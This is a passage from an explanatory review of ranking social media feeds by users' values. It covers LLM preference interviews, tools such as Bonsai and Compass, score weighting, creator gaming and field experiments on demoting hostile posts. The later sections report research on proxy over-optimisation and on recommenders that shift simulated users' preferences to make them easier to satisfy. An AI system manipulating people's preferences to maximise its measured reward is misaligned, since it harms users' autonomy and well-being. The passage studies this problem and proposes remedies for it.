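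Kolluri and colleagues reply that engagement ranking already creates filter bubbles and gives people no controls for leaving them. That is a fair criticism of existing feeds, but someone who deliberately chose a narrow feed may be less inclined to leave it.

The proposed safeguards limit that choice. Epstein and colleagues suggest promoting values that people hold across party lines, but say researchers still need to find out which values those are and whether promoting them works. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest capping how far anyone can push a value away from what the rest of the population sees. If the cap were set at the tenth percentile, and users at that percentile saw tradition in two of every hundred posts, someone who set tradition to −1 would still see about two. Nobody has tested this either. The cap would limit how many such posts are removed without affecting which ones remain.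 If the remaining two were the angriest posts about tradition on X, the user would have even more reason to want them gone.

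## Interviewing users about the feed they want

Users can write a sentence to express a wish that sliders cannot capture, such as "caring, but only in political posts". Language models can now judge thousands of posts against that sentence, but it is hard for users to know what to write.

In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this difficulty the articulation gap. People want a custom feed but don't foresee the choices that would make it a good one. For example, someone might ask for funny posts but not say how much sarcasm they can tolerate. Without guidance, people mostly name topics, because they think feeds work that way, and forget to exclude content that would spoil the feed.

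The researchers link this to two findings from psychology. People believe they understand something in detail until they have to explain it step by step, and they plan for the ideal case while overlooking what could go wrong. Librarians have long dealt with a similar problem by treating a reader's first question as provisional and asking more about what the reader needs.

### From two sentences to a scoring guide

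Popowski and colleagues built an interviewer on OpenAI's GPT-5. The user types a first description of the feed, and the interviewer asks one question at a time. It starts with the feed's purpose, asking what a post should do for the user and how they want to feel. Next it asks about relevance, including related topics the user might welcome and subtopics they would rather avoid. Finally, it asks about the qualities of a good post, such as its tone or whether it should stick to facts.

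After each answer, the user marks the preference as mildly preferred, preferred or essential. The interviewer aims for two or three questions per stage and moves on early if the user repeatedly has no preference. The interviewer then writes a specification, which the user can correct.

One participant initially asked for unbiased, well-sourced news that they could trust not to be fake. After the interview, this became a feed about the United States, with foreign news only where it clearly affects the country. The specification listed the score each kind of post should get.

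| Score | Kind of post |
|---|---|
| 0.8–1.0 | A calm summary of verified facts, with brief background and a link to a reputable source |
| 0.5–0.7 | Facts and a link, but little background |
| 0.3–0.5 | An accurate summary that names its source without linking to it |
| 0.1–0.2 | A single fact in calm wording, with no link or context |
| 0 | Misinformation, rumours presented as fact, or pure opinion |

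It also lowered scores for alarmist wording, long lists of statistics and unexplained jargon. The published example leaves out the conversation, so it isn't clear whether the participant raised the American focus or agreed to a suggestion.

The system applies the specification in two passes. In the first, the language model drops posts that fit none of the broad topics the feed could include. In the second, it rates each remaining post from 0 to 1 against the full specification, and the highest-rated posts make up the feed. Neither pass takes engagement into account. When the researchers tried a single pass, posts on topics the user had ruled out could still score well by meeting the other criteria. With two passes, a well-sourced report on a council election in Portugal would probably pass the first filter, because it concerns politics, but score lower in the second because it has no clear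 bearing on the US.

### Did people prefer the result?

Popowski and colleagues tested the method on 400 American X users, whom they paid $11 each for about 40 minutes. Everyone first wrote a description of a feed they would like, with little guidance. The researchers then randomly assigned them to produce a second description either through the interview or by writing again after reading instructions. The instructions covered the same points as the interview: the feed's purpose, its topics, how they wanted to feel, and what to prioritise or avoid.

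The system built two feeds for each participant from a fixed pool of 20,000 posts on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders create feeds. Participants saw the top twenty posts from each feed side by side, without being told which was which.

| | Interview | Written instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the new feed | 48% | 33% |
| No preference | 23% | 37% |
| Preferred the first feed | 29% | 28% |

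The interview group had a statistically significant preference for the new feed, while the group given written instructions did not. The difference between the groups was modest but also significant. Interviewed participants liked 56% of the posts in their new feed, up from 50% in their first, and disliked 22%, down from 28%. The written instructions made no significant difference to post ratings, apparently because a list of things to consider is easier to skip than a question. Several people in that group said they could hardly tell their two feeds apart because they had changed so little in their descriptions.

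However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the questions. The interviewer turned people's answers into a graded scoring guide, while the paper describes no rewriting of the descriptions people typed themselves. A language model may rank posts better simply because it has a detailed guide. To find out how much the answers contributed, researchers could add a third group in which a model expands each person's first description without asking them anything.

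The interview also seems to have made people harder to please. Interviewed participants rated the posts in their first feed lower than the other group did, although both groups described that feed under the same conditions. Popowski and colleagues suggest that the interview made people think harder about what they wanted. Seeing better posts alongside the old ones could have had the same effect. In the researchers' statistical model, the gap between the groups' ratings of the first feed (0.31) is slightly larger than the improvement from the interview (0.25), so interviewed people rated their improved feed about as highly as the others rated their unimproved one. An interview might improve a feed and raise its user's standards by a similar amount, leaving the user no more satisfied.

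The interview took longer than writing but was no more tiring, though a few people disliked waiting for the model's replies. On a workload questionnaire with scales from 0 to 20, interviewed participants reported less time pressure (2.8 versus 3.9) and less frustration (3.4 versus 4.0), and felt more successful (17.1 versus 15.1). Mental demand and effort did not differ reliably. Participants were paid to finish, so their patience is weak evidence of what ordinary users would tolerate.

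Participants rated the posts in one session, so the study cannot show whether they would still prefer the interview feed a week later, open it instead of their usual one, or be better off for using it. Some may also have recognised the feed they had worked harder on and favoured it for that reason.

### When more detail makes a feed worse

Many of the people who preferred their first feed found the interview feed repetitive. One Star Wars fan got posts that had nothing to do with Star Wars, probably because few posts in the pool met all of this person's conditions, so posts matching minor preferences took the place of posts about Star Wars. A few participants made requests so specific that their feeds were empty. Because the system rates posts one at a time, it can't act on a request for variety.

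This problem was worse in an earlier version of the interview. In a study of 102 people, 40% preferred the interview feed and 38% preferred the one they had described themselves. One participant had wanted positive posts that would help them grow, but the interview produced a specification about fashion. They preferred the feed they had described themselves because it was more positive. Popowski and colleagues then added the importance ratings and told the interviewer to suggest ways of broadening a feed when a user's wishes became too specific. The larger study had a better result after these changes, but Popowski and colleagues made several at once, so it's unclear which of them helped.

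Importance ratings resolve only some conflicts between a user's preferences. If a user marks both "positive" and "about science" as essential, the ratings don't indicate which the system should give up when no post is both.

### Building a feed and keeping it

*Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) presents a Princeton tool for Bluesky that gave people feeds they could use in daily life. Users describe the feed they want, without being interviewed, and a language model turns the description into settings they can edit. In a Princeton news article, *What happens when social media users take back control?*, Schwarz (2026) gives the example of someone who wants funny posts about dogs and updates on the football club Arsenal, but nothing distressing or political.

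Bonsai builds the feed in four steps. It first suggests accounts, hashtags, searches and existing feeds to draw on, and lists of subjects to include or limit. It then collects recent posts from the sources the user keeps. A language model scores each post from 0 to 10 against the user's lists and drops any that score 0. Bonsai orders the rest by a mix of relevance, recency and popularity that the user chooses. Popularity is based on likes, reposts and replies, so other people's engagement can affect the order, but the user's own clicks do not.

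Fifteen people used Bonsai for a median of 11 days and built 36 feeds, 20 covering several topics and 16 covering one. For 23 feeds they also asked for particular formats, such as links to research papers, and for 15 they asked to filter something out or see less of it. One participant wanted colleagues' research posts without their political ones, and had tried muting keywords without success. Several enjoyed being able to like or reply to a post without worrying that the feed would fill up with similar ones.

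Keeping a feed good took more work than starting one. Four people put in considerable effort and found it worthwhile, and five were content after minimal edits. The other six were disappointed with their first feed and either stopped using it or built a different one. One participant wanted more control but also wanted "to continue to be lazy". Fourteen of the fifteen participants were academics, who may find it easier than most people to write instructions for a language model.

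Effort may matter less where people make fewer and slower choices. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) tested plain-language requests with users of Letterboxd, a site for rating films. Participants found the controls valuable (6.1 out of 7) and reported no significant increase in effort over a version without them. But someone choosing a film for the evening has more reason to write a request than someone briefly checking a social media feed.

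### Asking while people scroll

*Mapping the Design Space of Teachable Social Media Feed Experiences* (2024) recommends letting people teach a feed within the feed itself. A separate screen allows richer instructions but tends to lose people's attention. *Shape Your Feed* (2026) describes a conversational version that translates a platform's numerical data about posts into words so that a language model can adjust the feed as the user talks to it.

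*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested putting questions to users inside YouTube Shorts, YouTube's short-video feed. If a user watches several gossip clips and then dislikes one, the system might suggest a request to avoid celebrity gossip, which the user can accept or ignore. It also asks whether particular videos fit the user's earlier requests, and periodically summarises what they have been watching. It carries out requests by hiding unwanted videos and playing wanted ones in a background tab, so that YouTube's algorithm recommends more like them.

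Fifteen people, mostly young adults, used the system for up to five half-hour sessions over ten days. Eight had Compass, and seven had a version whose controls sat on a separate page. Compass users refined their requests 11.5 times on average. The other group made one refinement in total, and one person in it forgot the tool existed. But even saying that a video fit a request counted as a refinement, so these counts don't measure how much people reconsidered what they wanted.

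Videos that matched people's requests for more of something made up 49.3% of feeds with Compass and 20.3% of feeds without it. Barua and colleagues attribute this largely to the background viewing, which ran 21.5 times per person with Compass and 5.9 times without. Better-considered requests may have contributed little. Compass users felt more in control, but their higher ratings for purposeful scrolling and time well spent could be due to chance in such a small study.

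### Do the interviewer's examples lead the answers?

*SparkMe* (2026), which describes a system for AI-led research interviews, defines a leading question as one that introduces new content, makes assumptions or evaluates what the person has said. By this definition, many of the feed interviewer's questions are deliberately leading. For example, the interviewer asked someone building a food feed whether they would also like kitchen gadgets, grocery deals, cooking fails, restaurant gossip, food history or opinions about drinks. Popowski and colleagues report that participants often echoed such suggestions and sometimes copied and pasted them.

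The researchers mostly regard this as helpful, because it saves effort and people partly construct their preferences during the conversation. People also recognise an annoyance on a list more easily than they remember it unprompted. But the choice of examples can change the result, just as the choice of value list changed how much weight people put on equality in the Alexandria experiment. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) cites evidence that chatbot surveys draw more informative open-ended answers than web forms, but some of that extra information may come from the chatbot.

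Some questions in the feed interviews didn't carry this risk. When someone asked for news about "my community", the interviewer asked which city or region they meant, and they had to supply the answer, northeast Ohio, themselves. But the interviewer asked a fan of the Buffalo Bills and Seattle Mariners whether posts should be strictly factual or could include some excitement. The fan answered "factual", marked it essential, and later preferred the interview feed because the first feed contained too many opinions. The suggestion may have uncovered a real preference, or the fan may have judged the feeds by a standard they had just adopted.

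Researchers could test this by asking two groups the same questions with different examples. If each group's specifications reflected the examples it was given, and people rated posts accordingly, the interviewer would be shaping their tastes as well as recording them. Popowski and colleagues did not run this test. They recommend presenting suggestions as provisional and letting people revise their answers, ideally after seeing the feed.

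### Reflection or a longer list of tastes?

Barua and colleagues argue that reflective preferences emerge only as people keep thinking about their goals. They criticise one-time set-up for assuming that people already know what they want. The feed interview is also a one-time set-up, but its opening question about purpose could prompt people to think about their goals. When asked what she wants from a late-night feed, Ruth might say she wants to calm down after a shift, and realise that gossip calms her better than documentaries do.

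However, participants in the study chose a type of feed before the interview began. If Ruth had chosen celebrity gossip, the interviewer would probably have asked which celebrities she likes and how much snark she enjoys. Her answers would have improved her gossip feed, but they wouldn't have shown whether she endorses her taste for gossip, because nobody would have asked whether she wanted to spend an hour on it at all.

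The interviewer also had no data on what participants watched or read, so it couldn't point out conflicts between their answers and their habits. Popowski and colleagues suggest that future systems could start from observed behaviour and discuss it with the user. Ruth, for example, might have a second interview after two weeks to discuss a record of what she had watched.

A longer conversation may not be enough. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) used ten questions that invited stories, then three to five follow-ups that quoted people's own words and probed unclear or inconsistent answers. According to its subtitle, interviews elicit "traits, not decision policies". Knowing that Ruth is caring and often tired does not determine what her feed should show first on a particular night.

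Having to write down their wishes sometimes made Bonsai's participants reflect on them, even without an interviewer. One wanted to see less of a political conflict that was harming their mental health, but felt it was wrong to ask for this when the people living through it could not ignore it. A form would not record that preference. An interviewer could ask whether they would accept a single daily summary instead, although that would also be a leading question.

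## Turning elicited values into a ranking objective

A slider setting, a survey answer or an interview gives a platform another score for each post. The platform still has to decide how much weight to give that score relative to predicted engagement. Ignoring engagement would be risky because people state only a few of their preferences, and a system has to infer the rest from their behavior.

### Ways to combine the scores

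The usual way is to add them. In the running example, post A (the hostile political post) had an engagement score of 1.02 and post B (the careful explainer) had 0.18. Dividing both by 1.02 puts them on the same scale as the value scores, so A gets 1 and B still gets about 0.18. Their value scores were 0.10 and 0.70. If λ is the share of the weight that goes to values, then

combined score = (1 − λ) × engagement + λ × value score

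| Share of weight on values | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| 58% | 0.478 | 0.482 |
| 70% | 0.37 | 0.54 |

B ranks above A, the hostile post, only once values carry about 58% of the weight, so an even split still ranks A first.

That percentage means little unless we know the scales of the scores. In the film experiments for *CTRL-Rec*, adding raw scores worked worse than ranking the films by each measure and averaging their positions, probably because the two sets of scores were spread out very differently. With only posts A and B, averaging positions would move the tipping point to exactly 50%. The study with Letterboxd users put 99.5% of the weight on people's requests, but engagement could still affect the order, because one place in the request ranking was worth 199 places in the engagement ranking and the film dataset had about 87,000 titles.

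A platform can instead remove posts below a minimum value score and rank the rest by engagement. With a minimum of 0.3, it would remove post A no matter how many replies the post would attract. This suits standards that no amount of engagement should override, but near the cut-off, a small labeling error can decide whether a post is shown. If another reader's labels gave A 0.34 and B 0.46, as in the earlier example, both posts would pass and A would rank first again.

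Multiplying the two scores needs no cut-off. It gives A 0.10 and B 0.126, so B narrowly outranks A. However, any post with a value score of zero drops to the bottom. Most value labels are zero, so a friend's news about a new flat could vanish from the feed.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues considered a strict order of priority among the values themselves, in which a person's top value always takes precedence. If Ruth, the nurse, put caring first, a post that expressed slightly more caring would rank above one that strongly expressed independence, her second choice. They preferred a weighted sum because Schwartz holds that people's attitudes and behaviour depend on trade-offs among all their values.

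Outside researchers usually have to rerank posts that the platform has already selected. They can sort these posts purely by value score, which puts B first, as if values had all the weight, but engagement still helped decide which posts the platform selected.

### Choosing the weights

Employees typically set the weights by combining the results of experiments and surveys with their own judgement. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, offer them a more systematic method. They compare signals, such as likes or clicks, on three properties:

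- Value-faithfulness is how much more often people give the signal to posts they would value on reflection than to other posts.
- Noise is the error in the platform's predictions of the signal, which tends to be larger when there is little data.
- Strategy-robustness is how hard it is for creators to inflate the signal.

In their model, two creators compete for the top place in one user's feed, and the user would value one creator's post more. The weights most likely to put that post first follow a simple rule:

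weight on a signal ∝ value-faithfulness ÷ variance of its predictions

Suppose "worth your time" answers are three times as faithful as likes (0.3 against 0.1), but so few people answer that the predictions have six times the variance. The rule gives likes a weight of 0.1/1 = 0.1 and the survey a weight of 0.3/6 = 0.05, so likes should count twice as much. If the platform collected enough answers to cut the survey's variance to twice that of likes, the survey's weight would rise to 0.3/2 = 0.15, more than that of likes. Collecting more answers can therefore improve a feed more than increasing the survey's weight alone.

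The rule assumes that errors in different signals are independent. This may not hold when one language model produces all the value labels, since a model that misses sarcasm in a post could mislabel that post for both caring and tolerance.

Milli and colleagues tested the rule on a dataset of about 70 million web links shared on Facebook. They had no survey answers, so they treated the "love" reaction as a sign of value and judged the other five reactions by how closely they correlated with it. They estimated weights from one month's data in 2017 and used them to rank the next month's links. Weights that allowed for noise produced more of this estimated value than weights that ignored it, and more than Facebook's own weights, which counted each emoji reaction as five likes. The weights that allowed for noise also led to less misinformation and better sources, although the rule didn't take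 either into account.

But the test ranked old links in the same order for everybody, and a "love" is itself a form of engagement. The result is decent evidence for taking noise into account but much weaker evidence that readers would have valued the new ranking.

### How creators respond

Creators adapt to the ranking weights once they work out what the feed rewards. According to leaked Facebook documents that Milli and colleagues cite, political parties in the EU felt that a change to the algorithm had forced them to be more negative and that this had led them towards more extreme policies.

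In the model, gaming does not change which weights are best for the user, because both creators put in the same effort, their efforts cancel out, and the better post comes first as often as before. Gaming does leave the creators worse off, since each has to put in effort just to keep up with the other. They would be better off if the platform put more weight on signals that are hard to inflate.

This result depends on gaming being equally easy for both creators and not changing the quality of their posts. Real creators differ in how willing and able they are to provoke people, and a party that turns negative to rank higher has changed what its followers read, so it seems safer to assume that gaming harms users too.

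Value labels may be especially easy to game, because a few words of concern can raise a post's score. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that post A's author presents the attack as anger on behalf of the sick, which raises the post's value score to 0.52. Values would then need 82% of the weight, instead of 58%, for post B to rank first. Platforms can re-estimate weights regularly, as the Facebook test did each month, but Milli and colleagues caution that this isn't always the best response. Creators also have time to exploit each new set of weights before the next update.

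### Stating the objective in words

A language model can rerank posts from a written instruction, without explicit weights. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi et al., 2026) tested this on YouTube's sidebar. The data were viewing histories from 97 American adults, divided into 9,848 overlapping sessions of ten videos, and up to 30 videos that YouTube had recommended after each session. Three language models reordered these recommendations under two instructions. The first was only to match the person's history well. The second was also to widen the range of topics and political views, and to rank conspiratorial or extreme videos lower.

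The main results come from sessions with right-leaning histories, because the data included few left-leaning ones. The table shows the chance that a conspiratorial or extreme video ranked above another video. In YouTube's own order, this chance was 0.48.

| Model | Match the history only | With the added constraints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0.62 | 0.29 |

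The constraints made the rankings somewhat less relevant. The chance that a video on the viewer's main topics ranked above one on other topics fell from 0.57–0.61 to about 0.55, still above YouTube's 0.51. The request for a wider range of views had less effect. It reversed much of the narrowing caused by the history-only instruction, but the top ten videos were no more politically varied than YouTube's.

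The researchers chose these goals themselves, and no viewer saw the new lists, so the study shows only that a written objective can change a ranking. The labelling was also rough. Human judges agreed with only 62% of the model's "conspiratorial or extreme" labels, and often disagreed with one another before settling on their own final labels.

Ghasemian and colleagues then built artificial sessions to test whether the models favoured videos that matched a history's topic or its politics when the two conflicted. For example, after a history of only strongly conservative videos about immigration, the models could favour liberal videos about immigration or conservative videos about something else. They followed the topic on abortion and immigration, but leaned towards the politics on elections, although the instruction did not mention partisanship. The researchers suggest that topic was a weaker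 cue for elections because elections overlap with so many other subjects. When all the candidate videos were on the same topic, the models favoured those that shared the history's politics.

With a weighted sum, a designer can calculate that B overtakes A at 58%. An instruction such as "match my interests but keep it varied" also implies a trade-off, but the language model determines that trade-off, which may vary by topic. A designer can find out what it is only by testing cases in which the cues conflict.

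### Missing posts and the cost of labels

Neither weights nor instructions can promote a post that the platform never selected. This makes it much easier to move posts down than up, according to *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), a guide for researchers who change feeds with browser extensions. An extension can hold back a hostile post and insert it a hundred places later.

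The guide describes several ways to find more posts, all with drawbacks. An extension can imitate scrolling to load more of the feed, but the platform has selected those posts too. Researchers can collect posts from a chosen list of accounts, but this may require expensive access to data. They can also use posts from other people's feeds, though the main risks are exposing something private and showing a post out of context.

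A platform can search its whole stock of posts, but then the amount of labelling becomes a problem. Labels for a fixed list of values are the same for every user, so a platform could label each post once and reuse the result. When a user types a request, however, the system has to judge every post afresh against that person's words. X gathers well over a thousand candidate posts for one timeline, so a single request would take well over a thousand judgements, and many more if it also influenced which candidates X gathers.

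Piccardi and colleagues reduced the computation in their own experiment by using a small classifier to pick out political posts and sending only those to a language model. *CTRL-Rec* goes further by training smaller models to imitate a large one, using 220,000 examples in which a language model scored how well a film matched an imagined request. One smaller model turns a request into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each film in advance. Multiplying the two lists gives an estimate of the language model's score. A new request therefore needs only one model run and some fast arithmetic, which makes it practical to search the whole catalogue.

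Most of those films were well known, and the language models' training data probably included text about them. Posts that are a few minutes old would be a harder test. The method also scores films one at a time, so it cannot meet a request for half comedies and half documentaries.

### Pushing an incomplete measure too far

Every value score imperfectly measures what someone cares about, and optimising it more effectively can make its flaws matter more. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) links Goodhart's law, which describes this problem, to research on how optimising a proxy can lead away from the intended goal.

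*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows how this can happen in a model of a feed. The designer cares equally about revenue, engagement quality, variety and community well-being, but measures only the first two. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four scores can total at most 100. The figures below are illustrative and fit this limit, with zero as the lowest possible score.

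| | Revenue | Quality | Variety | Well-being | Measured total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Fully optimised | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The measured total rises throughout. The true total also rises at first, so the system would look successful in early tests, but it ends up lower than it began. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, optimizing any incomplete measure eventually has this result. Roughly, the things people care about must compete for limited resources, further gains in any one of them must eventually take more value from the others than they add, and at least one unmeasured thing must be able to fall very low.

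The same thing could happen to a feed ranked by Schwartz's values. His list doesn't include accuracy, so a system that strongly favored caring might fill Ruth's feed with moving stories that never happened. Reranking only a couple of hundred posts limits the damage, because the feed can't be less accurate than the least accurate posts on the list. Accuracy could fall much further in a system that searches billions of posts or rewards creators for writing new ones.

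One remedy is to hold everything unmeasured at its starting level, so that any gain in the measured total is a real gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that this is difficult when nobody has a full list of what to protect. A platform could at least check accuracy and variety before and after reranking, and reject changes that reduce either.

Another remedy is to keep updating the measure. At the start of the example, revenue and quality are scarce and worth pursuing. Partway through, all four matter equally, and the designer should stop. This works in theory if the system changes the feed slowly compared with how often people update the measure, and never sacrifices one thing without gaining another that it measures. If it can waste resources freely, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to turn it off immediately. Combining both remedies reaches the best possible outcome in the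 model. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell support all of these remedies mathematically but did not test them on a real feed.

### When the feed changes the answers

Updating the measure means asking people again, but by then the feed may have changed how they answer. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) points out that a system trained to maximise long-run engagement has an incentive to make people easier to satisfy. The same could happen with survey ratings. If gossip fans are easier to please than people with varied tastes, a system that maximises Ruth's ratings over a year could raise them by turning her into a gossip fan.

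Carroll and colleagues studied this with simulated users, who drifted towards preferences that they expected the feed to serve well. The researchers compared a recommender that pursued immediate engagement with one that planned ahead. They also trained a version of the planning recommender with a penalty for choosing items that would poorly suit two other versions of the user. One had her original preferences, and the other had the preferences she would have developed if the recommendations had been random, which the researchers used as a rough guide to natural change.

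| How well the items suited | Immediate engagement | Planning ahead | Planning ahead, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Her original preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Her preferences after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead produced the most engagement, but with items that the original user would not have wanted. Adding the penalty brought the recommendations closer to what the original user wanted and reduced engagement by about 30%. Since the researchers trained the penalised system on all three measures, its higher scores on the last two show that the penalty worked as designed, but not that users would be better off. A simple value formula sorts today's posts by today's weights and doesn't plan ahead, but it can still shift preferences by accident. The recommender trained for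 immediate engagement did this too, though less than the one that planned ahead.

To use the penalty on a real platform, engineers would have to predict how a new feed would change people before launching it. Carroll and colleagues trained a model to do this from records of what simulated users had seen and chosen. Its estimates were sometimes very inaccurate, but they ranked the systems correctly. The researchers designed the simulation to reward manipulation. They note that nobody has yet measured how much unwanted influence of this kind occurs in practice.

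The penalty can also block changes that people would welcome. If Ruth came to enjoy documentaries, a system tied to her original tastes would keep recommending gossip. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will sometimes penalise harmless changes, and they do not want feeds to keep preferences fixed.

Asking Ruth again each month keeps the measure current, but can make a change that the feed caused look like a considered decision. Keeping her first answers avoids this, but leaves out anything she has learned since. To check whether the feed is changing people's answers, a platform could keep some randomly chosen users on the old feed and ask them and the new feed's users the same questions over time. If only the new feed's users came to care less about independence, the feed would be the likely cause. The platform could then show Ruth her earlier and later answers and ask which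 she wants it to follow.

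## Ranking for shared values and what field experiments found

Suppose Ruth thinks carefully about her feed and decides she enjoys posts mocking the party she votes against. A system that measured her values perfectly would show her more of these posts. When she reposted a few, the platform would show them to other people, including some who vote for that party, even though her answers contain no information about what those people want.

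Asking each user separately what they want to see doesn't solve the problem. In the simulated Twitter feed that ranked by stated preference, attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. If enough readers reward these attacks, politicians have a reason to write more of them, which changes the feed even for people who never wanted them.

Some researchers therefore rank feeds by values they expect most people in a society to share, regardless of what an individual user has asked for, though this requires someone to choose those values.

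### How researchers chose the values

Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, started from a survey measure in political science. It covers eight attitudes that make people less willing to take part in democracy in good faith:

- hostility towards the other party
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
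- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of other people
- unwillingness to mix with the other side
- biased judgement of politically charged facts

Jia and colleagues wrote rules for scoring how far a post promotes each attitude, scored posts by hand, and then turned the rules into instructions for GPT-4. Each post's total is the sum of its eight scores, and the feed ranks posts with high totals lower. They call this a societal objective function, meaning a ranking objective built from an established social science measure. GPT-4's ratings correlated at 0.75 with human coders' ratings.

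They tested the method on a prepared feed of political posts. In an experiment with 1,380 American Democrats and Republicans, moving the worst posts down reduced hostility towards the other party by 0.25 standard deviations compared with an engagement-ranked feed. Replacing those posts had a similar effect (0.20). A later experiment with 558 people used GPT-4's scores instead of human ones, and the effect was again 0.25. Neither engagement nor satisfaction fell. However, participants were not reading their own feeds, which would include their friends and favourite accounts.

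A published measure lets critics see exactly what a feed demotes, but it doesn't make the choice of what to demote neutral. For example, a post that gives good reasons to oppose a particular deal between the parties could still score on one of the eight attitudes.

Bridging instead favours content that people from opposed groups both approve of, or that has qualities expected to ease conflict, such as compassion or careful reasoning. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranker called Diverse Approval that uses predicted approval. A language model estimates how valuable, interesting and engaging a post would be to an average Democrat and to an average Republican, on a scale from 1 to 5. A post counts as bridging if both scores are at least 3, and the lower score determines its priority. The two posts from the earlier examples might score as follows.

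| | Average Democrat | Average Republican | Mean | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A (hostile political post) | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Post B (careful explainer) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A feed ranked by mean approval could not distinguish between these posts, while Diverse Approval could insert post B but not post A. Diverse Approval tests only the posts it inserts, and it replaces all the political posts already in a feed, including any that would have passed. The researchers did not systematically check the model's scores, so nobody knows how closely its imaginary voters resemble real ones.

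Bridging also penalises posts that one side dislikes, even if they are true. If post B reported a finding that embarrassed Republicans and their score for it fell to 2, it would fail the test just as post A does. Engagement ranking doesn't reward accuracy either, and a platform could check accuracy separately, but a bridging feed is still a poor place to learn facts that one side dislikes.

Diverse Approval was one of three winners of a contest that Stray and colleagues ran. Researchers submitted ranking algorithms, and a panel of academics judged them on scientific interest and on whether the team could realistically test them. The organisers added two rankers that use text classifiers from Google Jigsaw, which partly funded the testing of those two.

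In the field experiments below, researchers either picked the goals themselves or compared settings that a platform already offered. No experiment ranked a participant's feed by values elicited from that participant. The results can show whether changing a feed changes its readers, but they are not evidence that a feed built on Ruth's own values would benefit her.

### Moving hostile posts down and up

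In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used the same eight attitudes to score political posts in people's own feeds on X. A language model counted how many of the attitudes each post expressed, and the researchers treated a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. This threshold partly addresses the worry about legitimate disagreement, because a post urging senators to reject a compromise might express only one of the attitudes and would stay where it was. Post A would count as hostile if it called the other party's voters liars whom no decent person would befriend or bargain with, since that combines hostility, distrust, social distance and opposition to cooperation.

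The experiment took place in the summer of 2024, during the US election campaign, and 1,256 people completed it. A browser extension left all their feeds unchanged for three days, then altered the feeds of two treatment groups for a week. It moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group. For the other, it added hostile posts that came from other participants' feeds and fitted the person's own politics. Each treatment group had its own control group, whose feeds stayed the same. Participants answered questions about their personal values beforehand, but the reranking did not use the answers.

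The table shows differences from the control groups. Feelings and emotions are on scales from 0 to 100.

| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| People, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
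| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The changes in warmth were still present in a survey the day after the experiment, but the changes in emotion were not. There was no later survey, so the effect on warmth may have faded too.

The two changes had effects surprisingly similar in size. If only the number of hostile posts mattered, cutting them by 91% should have moved feelings about four times as much as adding 23%. The inserted posts may have stood out because many probably came from accounts the reader did not follow. Chance could also explain the similarity, since both estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the reduction and −4.79 to −0.17 degrees for the increase.

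These shifts over one week were only about 2 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Piccardi and colleagues compare them to about three years of change in American partisan feeling.

About three-quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they were telling the researchers what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Chenyan Jia, who worked on both projects, told Northeastern University that the team removed nothing because it wanted to avoid concerns about censorship. The distinction between removing posts and moving them down matters in principle, but people in the first group saw 91% fewer hostile posts, so for most readers the effect was practically the same.

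Reports differ on whether the cleaner feed reduced engagement. The 2024 preprint found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, though people liked 4.15% of posts in the cleaner feeds and 4.96% in the control feeds. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, a news report on the version later published in *Science*, reports that people with cleaner feeds spent less time on X and liked fewer posts. A small loss of engagement therefore seems quite possible.

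The sample also left out people on whom the reranking would have had little effect. The researchers admitted only Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer, and excluded the 26.5% of eligible users whose feeds were less than 5% political. If moving hostile posts down would not have affected those users, the average effect across everyone screened would have been about 1.6 degrees instead of 2.11.

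### Five rankers over several months

In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a larger and longer experiment, Stray and colleagues used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of five rankers or to a control group with unchanged feeds.

- Uprank Bridging moves up posts and comments that show reasoning, compassion, curiosity, respect or shared interests, or that tell a personal story.
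- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic also moves down insults, threats, stereotyping, scaremongering and moral outrage.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaces the most political fifth of posts, mostly with ones that defy expectations, such as a well-known liberal expressing doubts about immigration.
- Diverse Approval replaces political posts with ones that should appeal to both parties, and adds more if less than 15% of the feed is political.
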